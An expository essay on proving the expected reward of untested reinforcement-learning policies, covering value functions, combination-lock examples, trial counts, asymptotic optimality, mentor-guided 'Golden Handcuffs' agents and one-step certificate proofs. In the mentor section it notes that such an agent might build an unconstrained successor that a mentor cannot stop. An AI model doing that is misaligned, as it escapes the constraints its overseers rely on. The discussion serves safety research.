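# Proving the expected reward of untested behaviour in reinforcement learning

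## Policies, environments and expected reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent should act when guided by a numerical reward. The agent acts, its environment responds, and the agent receives a reward. Over many rounds, it should settle on a way of behaving that earns a lot of reward. Most methods evaluate a behaviour by trying it. A smaller body of work studies when an agent can instead prove, before trying a behaviour, how much reward it will earn on average.

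An agent that runs a chemical plant has worked out a new operating schedule that might raise the yield. One run of the schedule takes a year, but the agent must choose between the old schedule and the new one this week. It therefore needs to know the new schedule's average reward before the first run. Defining this average precisely requires a few terms.

### Agent, environment and policy

The agent makes the decisions, and the environment is everything outside the agent that it interacts with. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2025) gives the example of a program that chooses medical treatments. Its environment is the patient, its actions are drugs and doses, its observations are vital signs, and its reward might be +10 when an infection subsides. At each discrete time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward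 $r_t$. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

A policy specifies how the agent acts after every possible history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines it as a function from histories to probabilities over actions. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action after each history. A learning algorithm is also a policy, because what an agent learns depends on what it has seen, so one can ask for its expected reward like that of any other policy. Similarly, the environment is a function from a history and the latest action to probabilities over the next observation and reward.

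Textbooks usually simplify this picture by assuming a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the latest action. An agent that sees the state then loses nothing by ignoring the rest of the history. Leike drops this assumption, as do most writers who have tried to replace trials with proofs. Their environments may depend on the whole history and may contain traps, which are situations from which the agent can never recover the reward it has lost. They do keep the convenient but unrealistic assumption that the agent is outside the environment and affects it only through its actions. Leike grants that this suits a chess program better than a robot whose computer is part of the world it acts on.

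### Adding up rewards

The reward for good behaviour often comes late, so one has to decide how many future steps to count. The simplest choice is a fixed horizon, which counts the rewards up to step $m$ and ignores the rest. The usual alternative is discounting, which multiplies the reward at step $t$ by a weight $\gamma_t$. The weights have a finite sum, so if rewards are bounded, even an endless stream of them has a finite discounted total. By convention, rewards lie between 0 and 1. The most common choice of weights is geometric discounting, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for some constant $\gamma$ below 1.

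Discounting also produces an effective horizon, which Leike defines as the number of steps that hold all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the horizon is 459 steps, and cutting the sum off there changes the value of a policy by at most 0.01, on a scale where the best possible value is 1. A proof about an infinite future can therefore use a finite calculation with a known error.

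The effective horizon can, however, change over time. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studies the weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, under which half of the remaining weight at any step $t$ lies in the next $t$ steps. An agent with these weights has an effective horizon of a thousand steps at step 1,000 and a million steps at step 1,000,000.

With the horizon settled, the expected reward, or value, of a policy is an average over everything that could happen. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, writes it for a finite horizon in a form equivalent to this:

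$$V^{\pi}_{\mu} = \sum_{h} \mu^{\pi}(h)\,\bigl(r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_m\bigr)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mu$ is the environment, and $h$ runs over all histories of $m$ steps. The factor $\mu^{\pi}(h)$ is the probability that history $h$ occurs when $\pi$ acts in $\mu$. It is the product, over all $m$ steps, of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. The discounted version multiplies each $r_t$ by the weight $\gamma_t$.

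The value of a policy at any point equals the expected reward of the next step plus the expected value of the agent's situation after that step. This is the Bellman equation. It lets us calculate a policy's value by starting at the horizon and working backwards, which is easier than summing over whole histories.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small example of how much later steps matter. An agent has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1 every time. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the interaction ends permanently before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Over a single step the two actions tie: the safe one is worth 1 × 1/2, and the risky one is worth 2 × 1/2 × 1/2. Over the whole future, always choosing the safe action is worth 1, while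 always choosing the risky one is worth only 2/3, because each risky action could also end all later rewards.

Farahmand notes that the value is an average over infinitely many repetitions, so any single run can come out higher or lower.

### A lock with twenty steps

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes the combination lock, a classical toy problem that isolates what makes untested behaviour hard to judge. The version used from here on has 20 steps, with two actions available at each step. One action advances the lock to the next step, and the other ends the episode (one attempt at the lock). The agent receives a reward of 1 for taking 20 correct actions in a row and no reward otherwise. The horizon is 20 steps, without discounting.

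There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 fixed sequences of 20 actions, and exactly one opens the lock. That sequence has value 1 and every other sequence has value 0, including the twenty that contain a single mistake, so the reward does not show how close a sequence came. An agent that picks each action by coin toss has a value of about one in a million. An agent with a horizon of 19 steps would assign value 0 to every policy, including the winning one.

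Three versions of the lock differ in what the agent sees and in how reliably the lock works.

In the *visible lock*, the observation after each action shows how many steps the agent has completed, and the agent sees immediately when the episode ends. In the *hidden lock*, a wrong action still ruins the attempt, but the agent gets the same blank observation after every action, enters all 20 regardless, and learns only at the end whether the reward is 1 or 0. Any given sequence has the same value in both locks, but the agent learns more from a failed attempt at the visible one. According to Foster and Rakhlin, observing intermediate states makes credit assignment possible, which means working out which actions made a policy good or bad. An agent that fails at step 7 of the visible lock knows that its first six actions were right and its seventh was wrong, whereas an agent that fails at the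 hidden lock has ruled out only one sequence in a million.

The *noisy lock* also has visible steps, but the correct action works only with probability 0.99. Otherwise it ends the episode, as the wrong action always does. The value of the correct sequence is now 0.99^20, or about 0.818. Working backwards gives the same answer, since the value is 0.99 with one step to go, about 0.904 with ten and about 0.818 with all twenty. This value is an average over attempts, each of which gets a reward of 1 or 0. An episode that ends at step 7 may have ended because of a wrong action or bad luck, but advancing at step 7 still proves that the action was right.

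### The true environment and the agent's belief about it

All of these figures are for a known environment. Hutter contrasts Blackjack, where the odds follow from the rules and the best policy can be computed, with driving a car in the real world, where nobody can give the agent the probabilities. In the second case, "the expected reward of this policy" has two meanings, and it is important to distinguish them.

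One is the value in the true environment, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$. It is a fact about the policy and the world, and the agent's ignorance does not change it. The other is the value under the agent's belief. A belief, in this setting, is a collection of candidate environments $\nu$, each with a weight $w_\nu$ that expresses how far the agent credits it. The weighted mixture of the candidates, written $\xi$, behaves like an environment in its own right, and Hutter proves that the value of a policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the candidates:

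$$V^{\pi}_{\xi} = \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu}\, V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

As the history grows, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule and the same formula holds with the new ones.

Suppose an agent knows how the visible lock works but not the code, and assigns equal probability to all 1,048,576 possible codes. Under that belief, every fixed sequence has a value of 1/1,048,576. In the true environment, one sequence has value 1 and the others have value 0, so every believed value differs from the true one even though the agent has reasoned correctly. The agent could prove the figure of 1/1,048,576, but the proof would not help it open the lock. Misplaced confidence is worse. If the agent gives a wrong code a probability of 0.9, the sequence for that code has a value of 0.9 under its belief but 0 in the true environment, and a proof of the 0.9 figure would be just as sound.

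The second half of Hutter's theorem is that the best value attainable under a mixture is at most the weighted average of the best values attainable in each candidate. The gap between the two can be wide. In the lock example, no policy has a value above 1/1,048,576 for a single attempt under the even belief. An agent that knew the code in advance would earn 1 whichever code it was, so the weighted average is 1.

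Leike proves that if the agent gives the true environment any positive weight at the start, then the believed value of the policy it follows converges to the true value with probability 1. This guarantee does not extend to actions the agent does not take. Lattimore and Hutter show this with a pair of environments. In the first, the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. The second is the same, except that after a sufficiently long unbroken run of "down", every later "down" gives a reward of 1. The run has to last until a quarter of the remaining discount weight has passed, so always choosing "down" has a value of at least 3/4 in the second environment and 0 in the first. An agent that chooses "up" except for short runs of "down" sees the same history in both. In the second environment, its estimate for its own policy can therefore be perfect while its estimate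 for always choosing "down" is off by 3/4, and more experience of the same kind will not correct the error.

If rewards are scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1, the true value and the believed value of a policy differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions over histories, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. Leike proves this for general environments, and Foster and Rakhlin prove the counterpart for Markov decision processes. The bound is reassuring for a policy the agent has been running, but an untested policy may produce histories the agent has never seen. Under "always down", for example, the distance between the two environments of Lattimore and Hutter is 1, the maximum possible.

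### Trying, calculating and proving

An agent can learn a policy's value by trying it, by calculating it from a model, or by proving a bound on it.

Trying a policy means running it in the true environment and averaging the rewards. This requires no model, but it takes real time, and more than one run if chance plays a part. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) notes that a single execution cannot verify a policy in a random, interactive task.

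An agent calculates a value by applying the value formula to a model, its own description of how the environment responds. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) sketches an agent that does this. It first searches for a program that predicts its environment, then searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Calculation takes computing time instead of time spent acting in the environment, and it gives the value in the model, which may or may not be close to the value in the world.

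Proving a bound means deriving from stated premises, in steps that a machine can check, that the value is at least or at most some number. For the right sequence in the noisy lock, each of the twenty steps has a 0.01 probability of failing, so the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.2, and the value is at least 0.8. This bound is weaker than the calculated value of 0.818, but it holds even if the failures are not independent, which the calculation assumes they are.

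## When finding out by trial is too slow

The agent at the chemical plant could run the new schedule and measure the yield. Whether this is sensible depends on how many runs it would need. Four things can make that number impractical: randomness in the rewards, many policies to compare, rare failures, and irreversible mistakes.

### Four obstacles in numbers

Take a single policy whose reward varies from run to run. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far an average is likely to stray from the true mean. If the episodes are independent and each reward lies between 0 and 1, then after $n$ episodes the average $\bar r$ satisfies

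$$P\bigl(|\bar r - V| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

where $V$ is the policy's value. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to be 0.05, which gives $n = \ln 40 / (2 \times 0.01^2)$, or 18,445 episodes. The error enters as a square, so an accuracy of 0.1 takes only 185 episodes, while an accuracy of 0.001 takes 1.8 million. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case. For the correct sequence in the noisy lock, with its value of 0.818, the usual normal approximation gives about 5,700 episodes for an accuracy of 0.01. A plant with one run a year cannot supply even the 185.

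The hidden lock has no noise, but each failed attempt eliminates only one sequence, so an agent that never repeats itself needs about 524,000 episodes on average to find the code. An agent can need far fewer episodes when one policy's results also give information about other policies, as in the visible lock. When they don't, the total is the number of policies multiplied by the episodes needed to average out the noise in each. Estimating the expected reward of about a million unrelated noisy policies to within 0.01, with 95% confidence that all the estimates are that accurate, takes about 88,000 episodes per policy and 92 billion in total.

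Ruling out rare failures can take far more trials than measuring the average reward. Suppose a policy works perfectly except that it wrecks the plant once in a million runs. The probability of $n$ clean runs in a row is then $(1 - 0.000001)^n$, which falls to 5% after about 3 million runs. An agent therefore needs that many clean runs to reject, at 95% confidence, a failure rate of one in a million or higher. There is a 98% chance that the failure would not occur in the 18,445 episodes used to measure the average reward.

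If rewards lie between 0 and 1, missing a one-in-a-million failure hardly matters, because it lowers the expected reward by at most a millionth. Missing it matters when a failure loses far more reward than a normal run earns, so that rewards no longer fit between 0 and 1. The number of runs needed under Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of the reward range. If a failure loses as much reward as a thousand good runs earn, measuring the expected reward to within a hundredth of a good run's reward takes over 18 billion runs.

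Now suppose the hidden lock jams forever after one wrong code, which makes it a trap. The agent has only one attempt, which will almost certainly fail, and it can't use anything it learns from the failure.

| Obstacle | What the agent wants to know | Trials needed | At one per second | At one per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | One policy's value to within 0.01 | 18,445 | 5 hours | 50 years |
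| Number of policies | The code of the hidden lock (on average) | 524,000 | 6 days | 1,400 years |
| Rare failures | Whether failures are rarer than one in a million | 3 million | 35 days | 8,200 years |
| Irreversibility | Which action leads into the trap | Only one available | – | – |

Running trials in parallel or in a fast simulator can make finding out by trial practical for the cases in the first three rows. A simulator helps against a trap only if it includes the trap, which means somebody must already have known about the trap or been able to derive it.

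### What asymptotic optimality promises

One response is to drop the deadline and ask only that the agent behave well in the end. Lattimore and Hutter turned this into two definitions. Write $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$ for the best value that any policy could achieve in environment $\mu$ after the history up to step $t$. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every environment of the class,

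$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\bigr] = 0$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first $n$ steps goes to zero as $n$ grows. Such an agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time they take up goes to zero.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that, under any computable discounting, no policy is strongly optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer program could generate. The proof uses their pair of environments with the actions "up" and "down". To be optimal in the first, the agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", and after that it cannot discover that it is in the second.

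No computable policy is weakly optimal. For any computable policy, one can write an environment that computes the policy's next action, gives that action reward 0, and gives any other action reward 1. The policy then receives 0 forever, although the best possible value is 1. With the discount weights $1/(k(k+1))$, under which the horizon keeps growing, even uncomputable policies fail. With geometric discounting, an uncomputable weakly optimal policy exists. It goes through a fixed list of environments and acts as if the first one that fits the history were the true one. At step $t$ it also starts, with probability $1/t$, a burst of random actions that lasts about $\log t$ steps.

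An agent that randomises can avoid the result about strong optimality. One example is AIQI, from Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). AIQI has no model of its environment. It uses its history to predict directly how much reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps after each possible action, and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a fixed small probability $\tau$ it acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there are settings under which, with probability 1, the gap between AIQI's value and the best possible value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$.

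Their premise is a "grain of truth", meaning that the predictors AIQI considers must include the correct one. This is hard to satisfy because the correct predictor depends on how AIQI itself will act. The known way to satisfy it uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that can consult the device.

The theorem sets no time limit on "eventually". With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, it requires a $\tau$ of at most 0.0001, so AIQI makes at most one random choice in 10,000 steps, and it has to predict rewards 917 steps ahead. Suppose AIQI has two actions and has settled into a habit, but must depart from that habit twenty times in a row to get a better reward. Random exploration produces that run with a probability of about $10^{-86}$ per attempt, but the guarantee still holds because the agent has unlimited time.

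All guarantees of this form share the weakness. Under geometric discounting, an agent could waste its first billion steps, then start an asymptotically optimal policy afresh, and still be asymptotically optimal. The definition also compares the agent's value only with the best still possible from its current situation. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" therefore becomes optimal, since nothing it could do there would be any better. They also remark that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour. Somebody who must choose a schedule this week can't use asymptotic optimality to judge either option.

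### Agents that try everything

The guarantee may be harmful in a dangerous world. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, ends up either destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

Under the theorem, any event $E$ either happens or stops being accessible. The agent's destruction is the most striking choice of $E$. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action, lasting $k$ steps, would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. An agent that has permanently lost the ability to destroy itself counts as incapacitated, on the grounds that in the real world, losing that ability completely implies a great loss of other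 abilities. To illustrate how hard the ability is to remove, Cohen and colleagues mention that psychiatric hospitals have to worry about pens.

The proof assumes that the agent's value in the true environment never comes arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum (the No Heaven Assumption). Suppose the agent tries some course of action only ten times, although it keeps getting the chance to try it again. A second environment matches the true one until the eleventh try and then gives the maximal reward for ever. This environment is also computable, and the agent's history is the same in both. In the second environment, the agent keeps passing up a value of 1 for one that is lower by a fixed margin, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. The same argument applies to any finite number of tries, so an agent with a guarantee for every computable environment has to keep testing every possibility for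 ever.

The same arithmetic applies to destruction as to rare failures. If each try of a dangerous action has a 0.001 probability of destroying the agent, the agent's chance of surviving 3,000 tries is below 5%, and it approaches zero as the tries continue. A slightly weaker version of the theorem applies to weakly optimal agents, in which either $E$ happens or the opportunities for it become too rare to make up a steady share of the agent's time.

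This happens to the known asymptotically optimal agents even without the No Heaven Assumption, because of how they explore. One regularly draws an environment at random from its current belief and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Two others, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to learn enough from it. AIQI came after the theorem and is guaranteed slightly less than full optimality, but its constant random exploration also makes it try every finite sequence of actions again and again.

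How worrying this is depends on the strength of the guarantee. The theorem sets no time limit on the destruction, just as asymptotic optimality sets none on success. The argument also applies only if the guarantee must hold in *every* computable environment, including the contrived one that gives a reward on the eleventh try. An agent allowed to treat such environments as unlikely can stop testing for them.

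Hutter's agent AIXI decides by calculation whether to try an untested action. It maximises expected reward under the universal prior, a belief that gives every computable environment some weight, and more to those with shorter programs. How good its decisions are depends on this prior. Cohen and colleagues illustrate its behaviour with a simplified belief. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but with probability 1/2 the change never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If a test at step 100 still gives 0, the agent's probability that the change will never come rises to 102/103. Another test then has an expected value of at most 0.455, against 0.5 for always taking the first action. The agent therefore stops testing permanently, and it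 will never find out if it was wrong.

### Avoiding disaster by thinking or by trying

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy and Jessica Taylor, two AI alignment theorists, argued in an online forum about how people have survived so far in a world with traps. Kosoy had published a research agenda that aims to prove performance guarantees for learning agents. No agent can have a useful guarantee in all computable environments, so the agenda needs some assumption that limits traps. Kosoy suggested that humanity has avoided traps mainly because its environment is fairly favourable. A small group can rarely do something that ruins everyone, and large numbers of people rarely coordinate on trying something strange. In this view, human history resembles a learning process in which each life is one episode.

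Taylor objected that people avoid traps by thinking. Taylor's examples were nuclear deterrence and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer. Nobody is born knowing about ozone chemistry, and no one could work it out alone in a lifetime. People also can't test theories of deterrence by starting nuclear wars.

Kosoy replied that learning in the relevant sense includes thinking, and covers any process that starts without knowing its environment and comes to do well in it. Kosoy proposed a sequence of learners, from evolution through humanity to the individual, each more powerful than the one before and inheriting its knowledge. The environment is favourable if the first learner seldom falls into a trap and gathers enough knowledge, before the second takes over, to keep the second's risk low too, and so on up the sequence. For example, by the time people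 could build nuclear weapons, they had learned enough from earlier stages to know that a nuclear war would be a disaster.

Taylor questioned the kind of algorithm for which theorists can prove such guarantees, such as an agent that draws an environment at random from its belief. If this agent gives a 5% probability to a world in which nuclear war does good, it has a 5% chance of starting a war in each period of learning. Kosoy expected the agent to discard this hypothesis before starting a war, but left the formal argument open.

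Kosoy then reduced the problem to a panel with two buttons. One leads to heaven and the other to hell, the agent can't tell which is which, and pressing neither also leads to hell. An agent that presses the first button with probability $p$ has a value of $p$ in one possible world and $1-p$ in the other, so in at least one of them it loses at least half of the available value. Neither trials nor thought can improve on that. Kosoy concluded that a theory must rule out at least one of the worlds by assumption. Taylor preferred to keep both worlds and give up the guarantee, letting the agent maximise expected reward under a sensible prior. Kosoy worried that such an agent could be paranoid. If it finds it plausible that raising its left arm leads to hell, it will never raise that arm, and so will never learn otherwise.

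The ozone case does not settle the dispute. Kosoy thought governments had acted only after some damage was visible, and pointed out that CFCs never gave a small group the means to destroy humanity. Nuclear war is a better example for Taylor, since nobody has fought a full-scale one. But people still reason about it from smaller trials, including test explosions and the bombing of two cities, and use physics to extend the results.

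The two positions come close on that extension. Taylor listed features of the world that make it possible to reason beyond experience. The laws of physics are the same everywhere and act locally, most effects of an action fade with distance and time, and small things often behave like large ones, as when a city behaves like a nation. Kosoy found these reasonable and read several of them as a special case of the favourable environment, one in which most changes are in effect reversible as long as nobody pushes too hard. Both accounts therefore rely on premises about the world that no trial of the dangerous action has confirmed. Taylor still doubted that the real world belongs to any class of environments in which an algorithm with an asymptotic guarantee would be safe to run.

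### Leaving the exploration to mentors

An agent can also avoid risky trials by learning from a mentor who already knows the dangers. According to Cohen and colleagues, Kosoy proved a guarantee for this approach in environments with finitely many, fully visible states. The agent takes an action in a state only after it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's regret (the reward it loses compared with a benchmark) stays finite.

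In a general environment the same situation may never come back, so Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that decides when to hand over control to a mentor. It normally maximises expected reward under its belief, and it lets the mentor act more often when it expects to learn more that way. In the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help, but the guarantee again gives no time by which this happens.

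Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give a rate. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's belief also allows for a reward of $-L$, for some large $L$. After a long run of ordinary rewards, the agent has little to gain and a great deal to lose from trying anything new, hence the paper's title. It hands control to a mentor whenever the best value it expects falls to $-1$ or below. It also does so at random, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, and the mentor then stays in charge for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

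The first rule keeps the agent away from novelty. The agent's belief is a universal prior, so for any event that has not yet happened, it includes worlds that look like the past until the event occurs and then give a reward of $-L$ forever. If the probability of such a world is $q$, the agent's expected value is at most $1 - (L+1)q$. With $L = 100$, a probability of 2% is enough to bring in a mentor. The theorem about destroyed agents uses the same construction, but its contrived environment gives the maximum reward after one more try, which forces the agent to explore.

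Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+C}$, the agent never causes the event $E$ before a mentor does. $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and $C$ is a constant. They also prove a regret bound, which limits the number of steps at which the best mentor with a non-negligible chance of selection would do better than the agent by at least $\varepsilon$. The expected number of such steps among the first $T$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$, so for small $\varepsilon$ their share of all steps tends to zero.

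The mentor's share of the time falls toward zero slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent at step 1,000,000 starts a random handover about once in every hundred steps that it controls, and each handover lasts 230 steps. The mentor therefore still acts about 70% of the time at that point, and about a quarter of the time at step one billion.

The constants in the underlying inequality are also large. It bounds the sum of the squared shortfalls against the mentors, and that sum can never exceed $T$. Suppose there is one mentor, $L$ is 100, and the true environment has a weight of $2^{-100}$ in the prior, about what a 100-bit program would get. The inequality then improves on the trivial bound only after about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ steps. Raising $L$ to $2^{20}$, so that the safety result covers more events, increases this to about $3 \times 10^{43}$ steps. The agent may do far better than its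 worst case, but the proof does not show that it will.

The results depend heavily on their premises. The true environment must have positive weight in the prior, and its rewards must never be negative. The safety result also depends on the mentors, who must be available at every step and avoid the bad event even in situations created by the agent's earlier actions. The agent is also uncomputable. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without its constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

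They also acknowledge that the agent cannot tell good novelty from bad. If the mentors are the chemical plant's operators and none of them has ever run the new schedule, a large enough $L$ will stop the agent from trying it, no matter how much it would raise the yield.

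## What a proof of expected reward contains

If the plant's agent cannot run the new schedule and knows of nobody who has, it can try to prove how much the schedule will earn. It cannot prove this from past data and logic alone, because any policy that nobody has tried earns nothing in one environment that fits all the data and the maximum in another.

### Two environments that fit the same data

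The argument generalises Lattimore and Hutter's pair of environments, in which an agent's experience left the value of always choosing "down" uncertain by 3/4. It has four premises:

1. The agent has a finite record of its past actions and the responses to them.
2. The policy in question begins with an action that the agent has never taken.
3. Rewards are scaled so that every value lies between 0 and 1.
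4. The agent assumes nothing else about the environment. Any rule that assigns responses to histories and actions is possible, provided it fits the record.

Suppose two environments both reproduce the record exactly. After the untried action, the first gives reward 0 for ever and the second gives the maximum reward for ever. The policy has value 0 in the first and value 1 in the second. Both environments satisfy everything the agent has assumed, and the conclusion of a valid proof is true wherever its premises are true. Any bounds the agent proves must therefore hold in both environments, so the lower bound cannot exceed 0 and the upper bound cannot be less than 1. The agent already knew that the value lies in this range.

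The fourth premise is so permissive that the argument also applies to policies the agent has tried many times. The plant's records are also consistent with an environment that has rewarded the old schedule for thirty years and will stop tomorrow. Measuring a policy by trial therefore also requires the premise that future runs will resemble past ones. In Hoeffding's inequality, this premise is part of the assumption that episodes are independent and have the same average reward. For an untested policy, the agent needs a further premise that connects the policy to something the agent already knows.

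Statisticians meet the same problem in off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's value from data collected by another. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) studies it for single decisions. It splits the new policy's value into the part earned from actions the old policy sometimes took and the part earned from actions it never took. The data determine the first part but not the second. If the new policy chooses untried actions in 10% of cases and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its value is uncertain by 0.1 however much data the old policy collects. If it always chooses untried actions, the uncertainty is 1, as in the two-environment argument.

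To prove anything more, the agent has to replace the fourth premise with one that rules out at least one of the two environments, so every useful certificate depends on a premise about the environment.

### The premises in use

The strongest premise in common use is a known model, which gives the probability of every response the environment can make to every action. The rules of Blackjack provide one. With a known model, the agent can calculate a policy's value exactly, and the only remaining doubt is whether the model is right.

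A proof can also rest on the weaker premise that the environment is only known to belong to a class of models. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) give the example of an agent that must raise a number from between 2 and 3 to 90. At each step, the agent adds up to 0.6, and the environment adds a partly random amount that depends on two unknown parameters. They treat the parameters as extra parts of the state that never change, so that methods for a single known model apply to a whole region of parameter values. Their algorithms can prove that the task is achievable with a required probability throughout a region. The algorithms can also divide the region into a part where some policy achieves that probability, a part where no policy exceeds it, and a small undecided remainder.

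In their definition, however, the policy may depend on the parameters. An agent that does not know the parameters cannot follow such a policy, so it needs a single policy that works for the whole class, which may not exist. In Kosoy's two-button panel, each possible world has a winning policy, but no single policy wins in both worlds.

A prior assigns a weight to each model in the class. The agent can then prove bounds on a policy's value under its belief, including when that belief is the universal prior. As in the example of the lock with a hidden code, this value may differ greatly from the policy's value in the true environment.

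The remaining kind of premise links untried actions to tried ones through smoothness or shared structure. Suppose the plant has always run at up to 200 degrees, with an average yield of 0.7 at 200, and the new schedule runs at 210. If a change of one degree alters the average yield by at most 0.01, the new yield lies between 0.6 and 0.8. If the limit is 0.05, the range is 0.2 to 1. Khan and colleagues use such assumptions and suggest varying the limit to see how much the conclusion depends on it. Past data can show that a limit is too low, but they cannot show that it holds above 200 degrees.

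### Proving a bound one step at a time

Suppose the agent has a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Let $r(s,\pi(s))$ be the expected reward when policy $\pi$ acts in state $s$, let $s'$ be the next state, and let $\gamma$ be a discount factor below 1. The agent proposes a bounded function $W$ that assigns a number to every state, and checks that for every state $s$

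$$W(s) \le r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W(s')]$$

If every check succeeds, $W(s)$ is a lower bound on the value of $\pi$ from state $s$.

The proof works by repeated substitution. The inequality holds at the first state $s_0$. It also holds at the next state $s_1$, so the agent can replace $W(s_1)$ on the right-hand side with its own bound. After $n$ substitutions,

$$W(s_0) \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1}\bigr] + \gamma^{n}\,\mathbb{E}[W(s_n)]$$

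As $n$ grows, the sum of rewards approaches the value of $\pi$. The last term goes to zero because $W$ is bounded and $\gamma^n$ goes to zero. Therefore $W(s_0) \le V^{\pi}(s_0)$. The same proof with the inequality reversed gives an upper bound.

Each check involves only one state and the states that can follow it, so the proof doesn't require listing or simulating whole runs. $W$ can come from any source, even a guess or an untrusted program, because a bad $W$ fails a check. The policy's true value function always passes because it satisfies the Bellman equation, which is the same condition with an equals sign. Reinforcement learning algorithms often estimate this function already. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable rewards, the function also yields certificates for goals such as "always eventually return to the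 charging station". The paper's experiments solved the equations directly in a small grid world, so they don't show how often a learned estimate would pass.

The proof is valid only if $W$ is bounded. For example, an agent might move forward one position at a time along an endless corridor and never receive a reward. The function $W(s) = \gamma^{-s}$, where $s$ is the position, passes every check with equality, but only because $W$ is always larger at the next position. It assigns the starting position a value of 1, although the true value is 0.

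Without discounting, even a bounded $W$ can pass the check and still overstate the expected reward. For example, if the lock has a "wait" action that changes nothing, a policy of waiting for ever never opens the lock, yet $W = 1$ passes the check because 1 is at most 0 + 1. *Aiming Low Is Harder* (Hark, Kaminski and colleagues, 2019) analyses how proving lower bounds differs from proving upper bounds for programs that use randomness. When the quantities are never negative, the one-step check is enough to prove an upper bound on an expected value, but a lower bound needs extra conditions, because the true value is the smallest solution of the equations and a function can pass the check while lying above it.

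*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem for finite models by giving each state a second number, an upper bound on its distance from the goal. Under a fixed policy, this number must be at least one more than the smallest among the possible next states. It must also be finite for any state with a positive lower bound on its chance of reaching the goal. Under the waiting policy, the only next state is the current one, so its number would have to be at least one more than itself. No finite number satisfies this, so the claim of $W = 1$ fails.

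### Twenty checks for the noisy lock

A fixed horizon avoids these complications because the substitutions end after a known number of steps. In the noisy lock, suppose the agent knows the correct sequence and knows that each correct action works with probability 0.99. Let $W_k$ be its proposed bound with $k$ steps to go. The last correct action earns an expected reward of 0.99, so the agent must check that $W_1 \le 0.99$. For each of the other 19 steps, it must check that $W_k \le 0.99\,W_{k-1}$. The choice $W_k = 0.99^k$ passes all 20 checks, and $W_{20}$ is about 0.818. The proof requires no episodes, whereas measuring the value to within 0.01 would have taken about 5,700.

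A simpler choice, $W_k = 1 - 0.01k$, also passes every check and gives the bound of 0.8 found earlier by adding the failure probabilities. Any set of numbers with $W_{20}$ above $0.99^{20}$ fails at least one check.

Now suppose that each correct action actually works with probability 0.98. The value of the sequence is then $0.98^{20}$, or about 0.668. The proof is still valid, since 0.818 follows from its premises, but its conclusion is false for the actual lock. An error of 0.01 in the premise about single steps produces an error of 0.15 in the value.

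The agent can lower its risk of relying on a false premise by choosing a weaker one, but then its conclusion is weaker too. The table shows what the agent can conclude about the correct sequence under several premises, with figures rounded.

| Premise about the correct actions | What the agent can prove |
|---|---|
| Each works with probability 0.99 | The value is 0.818 |
| Each works with probability at least 0.98 | The value is at least 0.668 |
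| The first works with probability 0.99, and the probability changes by at most 0.001 from one step to the next | The value is at least 0.674 |
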